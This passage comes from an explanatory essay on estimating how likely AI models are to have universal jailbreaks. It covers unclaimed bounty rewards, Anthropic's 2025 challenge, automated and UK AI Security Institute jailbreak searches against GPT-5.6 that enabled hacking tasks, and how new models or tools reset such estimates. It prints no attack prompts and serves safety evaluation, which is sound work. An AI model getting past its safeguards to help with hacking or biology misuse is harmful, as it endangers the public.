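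OpenAI applied the July 2026 reward increase to GPT-5.5 as well as GPT-5.6, with less than three weeks of testing left on the older model. This might suggest that nobody had yet won the GPT-5.5 prize, but OpenAI may simply have wanted more applicants or decided to allow more than one winner. The rewards across rounds also don't work like Ozment's rising price, because both the model and the test changed.

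Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 was more informative because one of the winning teams found a universal jailbreak. A success like this proves that the version they tested had a jailbreak, whereas an unclaimed reward can only change our estimate of how likely it is that one exists.

Other tests of GPT-5.6 show why a failed search should be interpreted carefully. According to OpenAI, its automated searches for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a chip for running AI models. The best jailbreak they found completed 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Yet the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects more testing to find similar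 ones. These results don't cover biology, where the safeguards may be stronger, but they are a good reason not to start by assuming that universal jailbreaks are unlikely there.

### When a new model resets the estimate

An unclaimed reward is evidence about the system people tested. A new model needs a new estimate because both its failures and its safeguards may differ. Some of GPT-5.6's filters detect patterns in a model's internal activity, so OpenAI trains and tunes them separately for each model. A newer model can also be less safe in some respects. On a difficult set of severe biology prompts, tested without the filters, the share of unsafe replies rose from 4.2% for GPT-5.5 to 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

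Suppose a reward goes unclaimed, and the developer lowers its estimate of the probability of a findable universal jailbreak from 50% to 29%. The developer then releases a new model that has a 20% chance of introducing one, and any old jailbreak still works. The probability rises to about 43%, which reverses most of the earlier drop. If the new model is also more capable, a jailbreak may do more harm than before.

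Some of the earlier work is still useful when a new model is released. OpenAI notes that its regular outside testers build up knowledge of its models and safeguards, so they don't start from nothing each time. The developer can also rerun all known attacks on the new model, and the old list is a reasonable starting point if most of them still work. If few do, the developer should start new counts for Good-Turing and capture-recapture, because the old ones describe failures that are no longer there. That result wouldn't show that the new model has few failures, as with the old contest attacks that OpenAI reran on GPT-5.6.

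Smaller changes can also outdate an estimate. A new filter, access to a user's email or a longer memory may create a way to make the model fail that nobody could have tested before. Even an unchanged product may need a new estimate when people start using it differently. Ozment notes that complex software often gets a burst of bug reports after its commercial release, because customers use it in situations the testers didn't anticipate. A developer should therefore date each estimate and state which model, safeguards and tools it covers.
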